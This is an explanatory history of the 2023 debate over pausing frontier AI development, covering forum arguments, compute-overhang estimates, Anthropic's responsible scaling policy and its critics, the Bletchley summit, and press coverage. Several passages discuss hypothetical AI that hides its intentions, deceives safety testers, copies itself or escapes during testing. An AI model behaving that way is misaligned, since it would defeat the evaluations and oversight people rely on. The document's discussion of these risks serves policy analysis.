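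Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause, had already answered the argument for waiting. She did not see how anyone could know where the last safe point was. She wanted a safety margin because, if companies stopped one step short of superintelligence, a single breach of the pause would be fatal. She also thought it would be risky to try to time a pause precisely, since nobody knew how long it would take to win support for one.

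Manheim similarly argued that governments will be too late if they wait for an alarming test result before they start negotiating, since climate treaties can take a decade or more to negotiate and nuclear arms talks several years. His argument supports starting negotiations early, but not necessarily stopping AI development early, and he had no objection to a conditional pause. He thought the warning signs might come before his own deadline of 2025.

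Another forum member asked why there could be only one pause, arguing that an early one would give governments practice and institutions they could use again later. Mowshowitz had defended the March letter in much the same way.

### Barnett: a temporary pause might never end

Matthew Barnett thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that laws with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He described three ways this might happen. Governments might ban AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might extend a temporary pause, as Germany did in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a plan to close every plant. Or they might regulate AI so strictly that hardly anyone could build it, roughly as happened with nuclear power in the United States.

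Barnett cited the 1974 moratorium that led to the Asilomar conference as an example of a pause that ended. But he doubted that a pause on AI would end so easily if companies had to prove their systems safe. The AI that people fear most would hide its intentions, and he knew of no way to prove that a system wasn't doing so. He doubted that companies could meet such a standard in decades, let alone six months. His argument applies directly to the letter, which had asked for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt".

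Barnett thought that keeping AI from advancing for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He combined an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs with the time it takes to learn, and concluded that someone should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. That amount of computing is about a twentieth of what Epoch estimated for GPT-4, so a ban on anything bigger than GPT-4 would permit it. Since the price of computing halves every two or three years, even a ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would hold prices up for only about a decade.

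Barnett compared countries that might defy a pause to tax havens. Governments would like everyone to tax wealth at a decent rate, but a few gain so much by undercutting the rest that nobody has managed to stop them, and he thought AI would be far more profitable. He accepted that a police state might be better than an imminent catastrophe, but he found the case for catastrophe too abstract to justify a police state. He also counted the harm to people now alive if cures for disease and ageing were postponed.

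The anonymous researcher replied that governments could also ban AI research and chip improvements, which would be much easier than watching every citizen. The ban would still be drastic, and officials would have to stop people from publishing mathematics and code. Manheim doubted that a policy would stay in place forever once everyone agreed it no longer served a purpose.

Alexander thought a dictatorship was unlikely, because when international treaties fail, it is usually because countries don't sign or enforce them. But he took the rest of Barnett's warning seriously. He wrote that if someone had predicted a century ago that California would practically ban new housing, people would have said it would take a police state. Barnett answered that a housing ban can have exceptions, but a ban on AI in the United States would achieve little if people could train the same system in Switzerland.

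### Compute overhang

Barnett also worried about what would happen when a pause ended. While large training runs were illegal, researchers would keep finding methods that need less compute, and manufacturers would keep making better chips. Companies could then use all those improvements at once when the pause ended, a problem known as a compute overhang. Even if AI ended up no more capable than it would have been without a pause, it would get there in one jump, without the intermediate systems on which people might have noticed and fixed problems.

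One 2024 estimate is that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so the same result takes a third of the compute a year later. Later estimates differ widely, and many are higher. In the debate, Barnett cited research on image recognition that implies a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the anonymous researcher assumed about 3.2. Belrose added that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At these rates, after a pause of *t* years, the same money would buy the equivalent of 3<sup>*t*</sup> × 2<sup>*t*/2.5</sup> times as much computing power.

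| Length of pause | Gain from algorithms | Gain from cheaper chips | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.7 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Two years | 9 | 1.7 | 16 |
| Ten years | 59,000 | 16 | 945,000 |

The six-month jump, a doubling of compute, is small by industry standards. According to the estimate in the Future of Life Institute's policy paper, GPT-4 took about seventy times as much compute as GPT-3. The ten-year jump equals a little more than three steps of that size at once.

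The ten-year figure assumes that research continues at full speed, which it probably wouldn't. Researchers need big experiments to test whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one, and companies would pay for less research if they couldn't use the results. If algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, they would improve 58-fold over ten years instead of 59,000-fold. Nobody knows how much a pause would slow research. Barnett thought small experiments and published ideas accounted for most of the progress, and another commentator expected much of the research to continue in private until the pause ended.

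One reader of Belrose's post doubted that the price of computing was limiting the largest training runs. No company had yet spent a billion dollars on one. If something other than price was limiting these runs, cheaper chips would not produce such a large jump.

Another answer from supporters of a long halt is to lower the legal limit on compute as algorithms improve, as Yudkowsky proposed. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds a year to keep the best legal model from improving. A limit that started at the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations that Epoch estimated for GPT-4 would be about 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> after ten years.

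But a falling limit only stops people from using the gains, which would still exist. If the halt collapsed, companies could use ten years of improvements at once. Governments would have to raise the limit slowly, and Elmore suggested doing so through scheduled increases, which the researcher Jaime Sevilla had called a "moving bright line". Belrose doubted that governments would be this careful once the end of the pause had become a political fight.

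The limit would also become very hard to enforce. At Barnett's 2023 price, 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations cost about $340, and with chips sixteen times cheaper they would cost about $21. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses thousands of chips for months, but they can't find everyone who spends $21 on computing. A commenter on *Is Pausing AI Possible?* expected that even a strictly enforced compute limit would slow AI only by a factor of two or four, because methods would keep improving.

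The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a halt of decades, though a weak one to the letter's six months. It isn't decisive, because Yudkowsky and Bensinger would want a halt to last until somebody knew how to align a superintelligence, and a sudden jump would be much less frightening then. The danger is that a long halt breaks down early. Zach Stein-Perlman suggested in an email to Alexander that the United States might, for example, notice that China was catching up and abandon the pause, and the companies could then use the whole overhang.

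### Elmore: taking the case to the public

Elmore thought advocates had relied too heavily on influencing laboratories and officials in private. She wanted them to campaign openly for a worldwide moratorium on frontier models until it was safe to continue. She argued that the public currently had to prove that AI was dangerous, and that a pause would make companies prove that it was safe. She also argued that "Pause AI" was short and hard to misunderstand, whereas few voters could judge a proposal about alignment.

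Elmore's main example came from animal welfare, where she had worked. The Humane League attacks the meat company Tyson in public, while the Good Food Institute welcomes its investments in meat grown from cells. She thought the two approaches helped each other, because a company under attack has more reason to deal with polite reformers. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's most extreme members do to its moderates. She expected demands for a pause to make other safety rules look reasonable in the same way.

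She cited a late-August poll in which 58% of Americans supported a six-month pause. The poll is good evidence that the public would listen, but it didn't cover the stop with no end date that she was asking for.

Elmore's greatest fear was that a pause would become a partisan issue. She imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents then rejecting the idea. But she thought AI would become political anyway, and that staying silent would only leave companies to tell the public what to think.

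The anonymous researcher opposed such campaigns, and argued that public pressure would lead companies to favor safety work that looked good over work that was effective. In the worst case, companies would replace their safety researchers with publicists. Politicians would respond in much the same way. The researcher drew a comparison with environmentalists, who had persuaded governments to ban plastic straws and had opposed nuclear power, which produces little carbon. The researcher thought these risks outweighed the extra political will that a campaign could create, mainly because the best alignment research took place inside the laboratories.

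An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity, feared that campaigning for a pause would make AI safety like the environmental movement, large and passionate but at odds with the experts it needs. The employee contrasted this with a future in which AI safety is a lively community of people who know more about the latest models than anyone else and are ready to advise governments when the public demands rules. The concern was not only self-interested, though employees of AI laboratories have an obvious reason to prefer that outsiders leave them alone. The employee also mentioned a friend who had been told he was "worse than Hitler" for working on AI. Somebody replied that most people who now wanted a pause hadn't given up on alignment research, but had come to expect AGI sooner and so no longer thought there was enough time for the research to succeed.

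Elmore and the anonymous researcher both argued from selected examples. Elmore listed campaigns that had worked, such as those for women's votes and against drunk driving, and the researcher cited cryonics and molecular nanotechnology as fields that controversy may have damaged. Neither list shows how often public campaigns succeed. The researcher did approve of Elmore's decision to protest against Meta. Earlier protesters had gone to the companies that took safety most seriously, which put those companies at a disadvantage. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, jacobjacob writes that Elmore and Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, both attended the protest at Meta's San Francisco building on 29 September.

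Another objection to the slogan was tactical. In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) used the example of people who block new housing. They seldom say they are against houses, but say they want ones that are affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, which is hard to argue with. Advocates who copied them would demand strict safety conditions and never mention a pause.

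Remmelt, another contributor, wrote that many other communities also wanted to stop large companies from scaling unsafe AI. The anonymous researcher agreed but expected those communities to want very different remedies. For example, the AI ethics researchers who replied to the March letter shared many of its complaints but still rejected it.

### Alexander's types of pause

Alexander sorted these proposals into five types on 10 October. The table adds Yudkowsky's halt, which clearly belongs with the Total Stop.

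| Type | What happens | What ends it | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Pause | Companies stop for six months or another fixed time | The calendar | The March letter |
| Surgical Pause | Leading companies stop just before AI becomes dangerous | Rivals are about to catch up | The anonymous researcher |
| Regulatory Pause | Governments stop frontier training while they prepare | A working regulator | Manheim, Larsen |
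| Total Stop | The whole world stops frontier training | No stated condition | Bensinger, Yudkowsky |
| No Pause | Companies carry on | | Belrose |

Alexander explained the Surgical Pause with an example. If the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should stop for slightly less than two years. This gives researchers as much time as possible with the best models, and the West still finishes first. A single company with a big enough lead could do this alone, but it may not know how close it is to building dangerous AI or how far behind its rivals are.

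A reader called this way of thinking bonkers, arguing that companies, not countries, were building advanced AI, and that nobody wins by being the first to build something that kills everyone. If a system is that dangerous, the reader said, a pause should last as long as it takes to make the system safe. This rule is close to the anonymous researcher's, which let companies resume when they could show that a model was safe, not when their lead ran out. Alexander's label for that proposal therefore describes how the pause would start better than how it would end.

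Alexander's case for a Regulatory Pause was that regulators tend to fail predictably, by blocking good things along with bad ones. American drug regulators, for example, keep most medicines safe, but he thought their delays had caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. That tradeoff is terrible for most products but could be worth making for something that might kill everyone. A Regulatory Pause would not be enough if an AI could deceive its inspectors or escape during testing. People who expect that have reason to prefer a Total Stop, which Alexander thought might last a few decades, until people could train a powerful AI on a laptop.

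The March letter fits Alexander's first type only if the pause it called for would have ended after a fixed time. The conditional pause in the Future of Life Institute's policy paper is nearer to the Regulatory Pause. Elmore doesn't fit neatly either. Alexander connected her with the Total Stop, but she told him that he had relied too much on her opponents for the distinction between a pause and a regulatory pause. She and PauseAI mostly wanted a long pause that would give alignment research and regulation time to work, and would keep people alive if alignment turned out to be impossible. Quintin Pope was even harder to place, because he worried mainly about AI giving a few rulers or companies too much power. He opposed rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few supposedly safe corporations.

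Alexander was willing to consider a Regulatory or Surgical Pause, and a strict one if other countries joined. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. But he also thought it more likely than not that without AI, humanity would die out or be sliding into collapse within a hundred years, so he did not want to stop AI development forever. One reader checked the links he gave for this second estimate and found that none supported it.

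He also pointed out that governments could start negotiating a treaty and refuse to sign unless enough other countries did. The likelihood that China would say no is therefore not much of a reason against asking.

### What divided the participants, and who changed their mind

Many of the disagreements were about facts, including how hard alignment is, whether researchers can make progress with GPT-4 alone, whether an AI would deceive the people testing it, and how fast algorithms would improve during a halt. Experiments could help with some of these questions. A survey of alignment researchers would have helped with the question about GPT-4, but nobody in the debate had one.

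Other disagreements were about politics, including whether China would sign a treaty, whether governments would ever lift a pause, and how a public campaign would affect the laboratories. These predictions were harder to test in time to be useful, so people relied on comparisons with nuclear weapons, housing and animal welfare. A few disagreements were about values. Barnett gave a lot of weight to the people who would die while waiting for better medicine, and he rejected Bostrom's argument that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify an enormous delay.

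Alexander thought there had been too little real debate. He wrote that most participants "posted their manifesto and went home" and that the best arguments took place in the comments on Belrose's post.

Manheim reported the clearest change of mind, in a follow-up that Alexander quoted at length. Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued from the example of nuclear weapons, but not that it was nearly impossible. Barnett had mostly persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, and that governments might adopt a crude pause of fixed length. Manheim now agreed with Barnett, against Bensinger, about how bad such a pause might be. He was also surprised that many opponents of a pause were arguing against something its supporters had not proposed.

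The anonymous researcher moved slightly in the other direction. The researcher had become more optimistic about the campaign for a pause because of Elmore's willingness to discuss the overhang and her protest at Meta, but still opposed putting public pressure on laboratories. After reading the other posts and finding that so many participants opposed any moratorium, the researcher would have spent more time arguing that a conditional pause was better than no pause.

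Belrose persuaded Manheim that people disagreed about a pause mostly because their predictions differed, and hardly at all because their values did. Manheim found this encouraging, since more evidence about alignment would keep arriving and might eventually bring the two sides together. The anonymous researcher was less sure that it would. Good news about alignment would not have changed the researcher's view of a pause, which depended on whether stopping would improve the odds, however good or bad they already were.

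## Company safety policies against a halt, September to December 2023

On 19 September 2023, while the Effective Altruism Forum was debating a pause, Anthropic publicly promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. Advocates disagreed about this conditional pause. Some wanted to persuade every company to make such a promise, while others thought this would distract from saying openly that development should stop.

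### How Anthropic's policy worked

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's rules for which safeguards each dangerous ability requires before the company develops its AI further. Anthropic's first version (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), based on biosafety levels, the American standards for handling dangerous germs. It defined a catastrophe as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

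| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, like Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time | Test for signs of ASL-3, guard against opportunistic thieves, train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help | Make theft unlikely by criminals and expensive for states, and release the model only if experts try hard to misuse it and fail |
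| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

The policy works in four steps:

1. Anthropic tests a model every time its effective compute grows fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips.
2. The testers look for what a thief could get out of the model. A model therefore counts as ASL-3 if it could become dangerous with extra training that costs less than 1% of the original run, even if it normally refuses harmful requests.
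3. If a test finds warning signs and the next level's security is ready, Anthropic switches it on and continues. If it isn't ready, Anthropic pauses training and investigates. It may resume if the test turns out to have been too cautious. Otherwise it waits until the safeguards are in place.
4. If the model has already passed the next level, Anthropic locks away its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and its executives decide whether to delete them.

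Anthropic aimed to set its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, the model shows no warning signs when tested at 99 units, and the next test comes at four times as much compute, 396 units, about two-thirds of the way to the danger point. This works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute and the tests detect them. Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet put an upper limit on what a model can do.

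Anthropic set no time limit on a pause and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Its customers would keep the models they already had. The company later told the British government, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that its commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Anthropic's policy also left the company several ways to avoid a halt. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, and said only that it would do so before training an ASL-3 model. It compared the whole approach to "building the airplane while flying it". Its board could amend the policy after consulting a separate trust. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, the company might loosen the restrictions substantially. Anthropic also wrote the rules, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so nobody outside the company could make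 it stop.

### The "pragmatic middle ground"

The idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) came from ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, and from Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who founded its parent organisation, ARC. The forum post *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* preserves the original wording, in which the group offered RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. The two sides only had to agree on what evidence of danger should make a company stop, even if they disagreed about how likely the danger was. Someone who expected no danger would expect the tests never to trigger a stop, and so could accept the policy while giving up little.

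This compromise offered much less to people who expected the tests to miss danger. They worried that a model would hide its abilities, or that training might take it past the danger point between tests, so they wanted companies to stop without waiting for evidence.

On 26 October ARC Evals removed the phrase about a middle ground. The edited page, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), says voluntary commitments will not be enough and that the group does not intend them as a substitute for regulation. A footnote explains that readers had worried people would see conditional pauses as being as good as an immediate, global and reliable one. The page also says that if AI could cause human extinction, or automate AI research, an RSP might commit a company to pause indefinitely.

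METR also suggested an escape clause. A developer that thought its rivals were creating unacceptable risks, and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, might in some cases continue development. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR meant the clause to prevent careful companies from slowing down while careless ones went ahead, which was a long-standing objection to any unilateral pause.

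### Hubinger: "pauses done right"

Evan Hubinger, who had joined Anthropic after three years at MIRI, had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP). In *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023), he welcomed campaigns for a pause but complained that they had no coherent policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and so should ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. In his view, people with no such condition wanted a stop rather than a pause. He sympathised with them but didn't think a stop was realistic yet. He thought the best method even for them was an RSP with conditions nobody could meet.

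Hubinger's plan relied on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capability test measures whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself to another computer. Hubinger thought researchers could make these tests reliable with careful engineering. A safety test measures whether a model would ever try, and nobody knew how to make a reliable one. Companies would therefore start with capability tests and state openly that safety tests still had to be added. Governments would turn the companies' rules into law. By the time models might be able to take over, developers would have to understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception, or stop training stronger models until they did.

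Hubinger had political reasons for starting with the companies. He thought they would give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, and that governments are good at dealing with the reckless 20% of an industry once the other 80% has committed to a standard. He also thought early victories would bring advocates more influence, just as American presidents who get one law through Congress find it easier to pass the next.

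Hubinger was unfair to his opponents when he questioned the coherence of their proposals. David Manheim had proposed a regulator, a threshold and a deadline only weeks earlier, and Holly Elmore wanted a moratorium to last until it was safe to continue. They disagreed with Hubinger about what should happen in the meantime. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) lets training continue until a test finds danger, while a pause stops training until somebody shows that it is safe. Adding a condition to an RSP therefore wouldn't give supporters of a pause what they want unless the company agreed to stop now.

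### Christiano on policies and a pause

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (24 October 2023), Christiano wrote that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He thought a long, global and well-enforced pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce the danger much further than RSPs could. But governments did not share this priority, and he expected them to need much clearer evidence of danger before they acted. He was less sure about stopping large training runs only in the West, since chips would go on improving and work might move to countries with weaker rules.

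Christiano thought the danger in 2023 was low enough for companies to continue developing AI if they had a good plan for noticing when the danger rose. He guessed that very good responsible scaling policies (RSPs) could cut the risk to perhaps a tenth of what it would otherwise be, which would still leave a lot. He thought it was reasonable to complain that private companies running a 1% risk of extinction were not "responsible", and said the policies might need another name.

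He gave Anthropic's version more than a 90% chance of triggering its ASL-3 measures before an irreversible catastrophe. But the policy's tests were still rough, and he wanted outside audits and independent oversight of any changes to it. He also wanted regulation, and wrote that governments that shared his fears would already be requiring better protection before anyone trained a larger model. Some requirements, he wrote, could take so long to meet that they would amount to a pause.

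Christiano and Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that a global pause would be safer than continuing AI development, but they disagreed about how soon the danger would come and whether to ask for weaker measures in the meantime.

### Campos: no agreed level of risk

Siméon Campos worked on technical standards for AI and had spent several months studying how dangerous industries manage risk. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), he objected that RSPs leave out the usual first step of deciding how much risk is acceptable. American regulators, for example, require a nuclear reactor design to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. Engineers then list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each accident is, and change the design until it meets the limit.

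Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive in the outside world or to get past even simple security, but it did not give a probability. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that if an accident happened, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had been careless or unlucky. He asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew to estimate the chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction in a given year. Their answers were several times above 1%, and as high as 5%.

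One critic's informal survey of acquaintances is weak evidence for those figures. But even a 1% annual risk would be a hundred times the limit for reactor core damage, and core damage does not necessarily kill anyone. A company that accepts such a risk should be able to say so. It is less clear whether anyone could estimate the risk well. Campos answered that nuclear engineers had faced much the same problem in the 1970s, when they had few accidents to learn from, and that their estimates had improved with practice.

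He called ARC Evals' escape clause the "white knight clause" and thought it nullified the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the good ones and could use its rivals as a reason to continue. Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version, but it worried him that ARC Evals was offering the clause to everyone.

Campos proposed changes to RSPs rather than an immediate halt in their place. He wanted companies to call them "voluntary safety commitments" and to say at the top that they weren't a recommendation for public policy. He also suggested that companies promise to adopt measures strict enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level if all their large competitors did the same. He wanted independent experts to estimate how likely a hostile state was to steal an ASL-3 model, and what would follow.

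One supporter of RSPs found Campos's post frustrating. The supporter agreed that existing policies were insufficient, but thought the important question was whether they would make better laws easier or harder to pass later. Campos expected companies to push for a weak version and politicians to accept it, because it promised safety without slowing anything down. The supporter expected governments to have many more chances to improve the rules as AI became more important to the economy, but Campos thought there might not be time.

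### Conjecture's charge of lying

On 24 October, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accused other advocates of dishonesty in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023). They wrote that many people in AI safety thought all progress towards AGI should stop but believed this was politically impossible, and that these people promoted milder policies in public and kept quiet about a stop so that politicians would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably led others to believe something false.

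They said it caused them practical problems, because when they asked politicians for a stop, they were told that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. They complained that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had used the RSP to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. Amodei had described a pause that way on a podcast that month, though he also expressed some sympathy for the fear behind it. They praised Yudkowsky and Soares as the clearest public advocates of stopping, and said Christiano's silence was the most conspicuous.

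Leahy and Alfour wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to put out a press release saying that AI progress should stop and that there was more than a 10% chance everyone would die if it didn't. They thought safety researchers inside the companies would then say the same, followed by the companies' leaders, and that people who agreed could openly plan for a stop.

Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would be safer. He had written his post the week before because several people had asked what he thought.

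Other readers disputed the word "lying". In the comments on Leahy and Alfour's Effective Altruism Forum post, one reader pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the laboratories' safety teams held the belief they were accused of hiding. If they didn't, Leahy and Alfour were treating real disagreement as deceit.

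Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said a pause in training that let chips and algorithms keep improving might be worse than well-run responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He said a sufficient pause would mean asking chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. He also thought good RSPs could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them. Joe Collman asked why he was so confident that an RSP would ever trigger a pause, since everyone might die before the need for one became clear.

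Some of the better evidence for the charge concerned company leaders. A forum member recalled that at the Senate hearing in May, a senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus told the senators that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, and Altman then said it was that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". The forum member also noted that Amodei had recently implied on a podcast that his p(doom) was between 10% and 25%, an estimate he had not given in his Senate testimony.

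In *On Lies and Liars* (2023), Alfour answered a critic who argued that if leaving things out already counted as lying, courts would not need to ask witnesses for "the whole truth". Alfour considered this the worst objection he had received.

The charge against Christiano fails because he had said what he believed. It is stronger against ARC Evals' original page, where readers could learn that some people wanted a moratorium, but not that Christiano, the RSP idea's main author, thought a good one would be safer. ARC Evals corrected this two days after the Conjecture post, with a link to Christiano's views.

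Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, said accusations of bad faith make discussion impossible because nobody can then take an opponent's words at face value. Another commenter argued that Leahy's job would have been far harder if the heads of the leading laboratories had dismissed the danger as science fiction, as executives elsewhere might have. Someone replied that eminent scientists would have noticed equally capable systems no matter who built them.

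### Protests before the summit

Shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, a campaign called Control AI hired a truck that circled Parliament Square in London. A screen on the truck showed Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover, and Altman saying that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". On the back, the campaign described responsible scaling as having no checks, limits or control.

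Neyman considered the truck an attack on Christiano and thought the campaigners should have asked his permission. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it represented Christiano's views accurately but worried that people would assume Christiano agreed with the campaign. Control AI was anonymous at first, but later in October its website named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director.

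Other protesters targeted companies and governments more than fellow advocates. At the September protest against Meta, Elmore and others objected to the company's public release of its model weights. PauseAI protested outside the summit.

### The Bletchley Park summit, 1 and 2 November

Before the summit, the British government asked Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their safety policies in nine areas. One area was "responsible capability scaling", so the government had taken up the idea behind RSPs within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. It published links to the companies' answers, hoping to help them share good practice.

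Nate Soares reviewed the government's request to companies in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), with help from Matthew Gray. He thought most of the request was fine, but that it should have asked for independent risk assessments. Some of his priorities were beyond what a company could do by itself. He objected most to developers scaling up by default while the most conscientious offered vague conditions for stopping. He called this "a clear recipe for disaster", though a more dignified one than racing ahead without admitting the problem. A reader agreed that the burden of proof had to move to the developers.

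Mowshowitz, in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, summed up Soares's verdict as better than nothing but obviously not enough, and called him the world's toughest crowd. *AI Safety Policies*, a review from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was more favorable, giving Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. The scores measured how well the companies' answers matched the government's list of good practices, so a high score didn't mean that a company would stop when it should. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework.

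The governments at Bletchley signed a declaration but did not agree to a pause of any length. China signed too, which was evidence against the claim that nobody could talk to Beijing about AI. In *On the UK Summit*, Mowshowitz complained that the declaration neglected existential risk. He still called the summit a success, because the governments had promised two more, in South Korea and France, and even Meta had published a safety policy that people could now criticise. For those who wanted a moratorium, China's signature on a general statement was a small step, since it did not show that China would accept inspectors in its data centres.

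### Anthropic drops the pledge, February 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

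The company's announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributed the change to more than two years' experience. The next version, the April *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and an appendix on competitors. It also provides for outside review of the risk reports, which partly meets Christiano's wish for independent scrutiny.

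Campos made the best argument about the escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, but by 2026 ordinary competition was enough to excuse it from pausing. Leahy and Alfour were right that the policy could not be relied on to stop anyone, but the change is not evidence that the policy's supporters lied about what they believed in 2023.

Hubinger's case suffers more, because he had argued that companies would accept strict conditions that would restrict them only later. The same reasoning suggests that they will want to withdraw once the restrictions take effect, so his plan needed governments to have made the rules binding by then. In early 2025, a reader who returned to *RSPs are pauses done right* had already concluded that the title was wrong about voluntary policies, though it might be roughly right about RSPs that governments enforced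 internationally. The reader doubted that even 80% of companies would adopt reasonable policies if AGI came soon. The reply in the comments was that regulation had been part of Hubinger's plan from the start. That is true, but Anthropic's pledge lasted less than two and a half years, which left governments very little time.

Christiano's position holds up better, because he had said that voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation and that he mainly worried about whether companies would carry them out. The policy may also have helped while it lasted, if it made Anthropic prepare safeguards sooner. Laboratories still paused some work later in 2026, even though the pledge was gone.

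People who wanted a halt could reasonably say they had been right not to rely on companies. But Anthropic's reason for giving up the pledge was that its rivals would continue, which is also the main obstacle to a halt. A treaty would remove that obstacle only if governments could make all the rivals stop, and Anthropic's decision is not evidence either way about whether they could.

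## How the press framed the disagreement in 2023

On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's article, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about both proposals at the daily White House briefing. According to the White House transcript, he began with the open letter. He told press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it, and he asked whether it would. She replied that the administration had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and that a "comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate how the federal government handled AI.

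Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". "Would you agree that does not sound good?" he asked. Jean-Pierre and the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he continued. She repeated her answer about the process and added, "We have seen the letter", although Yudkowsky, the expert Doocy had quoted, had refused to sign it. Doocy also asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. She thanked him for the drama and called on another reporter. That reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic" and asked about an American journalist detained in Russia.

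The exchange is weak evidence of what White House officials would have thought of either the pause or the halt. Doocy's first question was about regulation and never mentioned a pause, so Jean-Pierre didn't have to say whether laboratories should stop for six months. His second question drew laughter, but he had phrased it as a joke, and the reporter before him had just asked whether Biden would throw the first pitch of the baseball season. Doocy also left out the airstrikes and changed Yudkowsky's claim, which was that everyone would most likely die if somebody built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions.

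Two news sites then left out the first question. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* treated the exchange as comedy about a "robot apocalypse". It introduced the quotation by mentioning the letter from "a group of tech figures" and never named Yudkowsky, so readers could easily have thought the letter predicted everyone's death. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, gave much more background in The Independent, including long quotations from the letter. But he wrote that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute", when the only institute he had mentioned was MIRI, and he left out the six months the letter asked for. Both articles also wrongly dated the Thursday briefing to Friday.

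### Musk and the famous signatories

Many journalists presented the letter as a story about the people who had signed it. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), published in Fortune, described the letter in its headline as calling for a "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I." The caption under Musk's photograph more accurately called it a pause, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked companies to stop voluntarily and wanted governments to step in only if they didn't.

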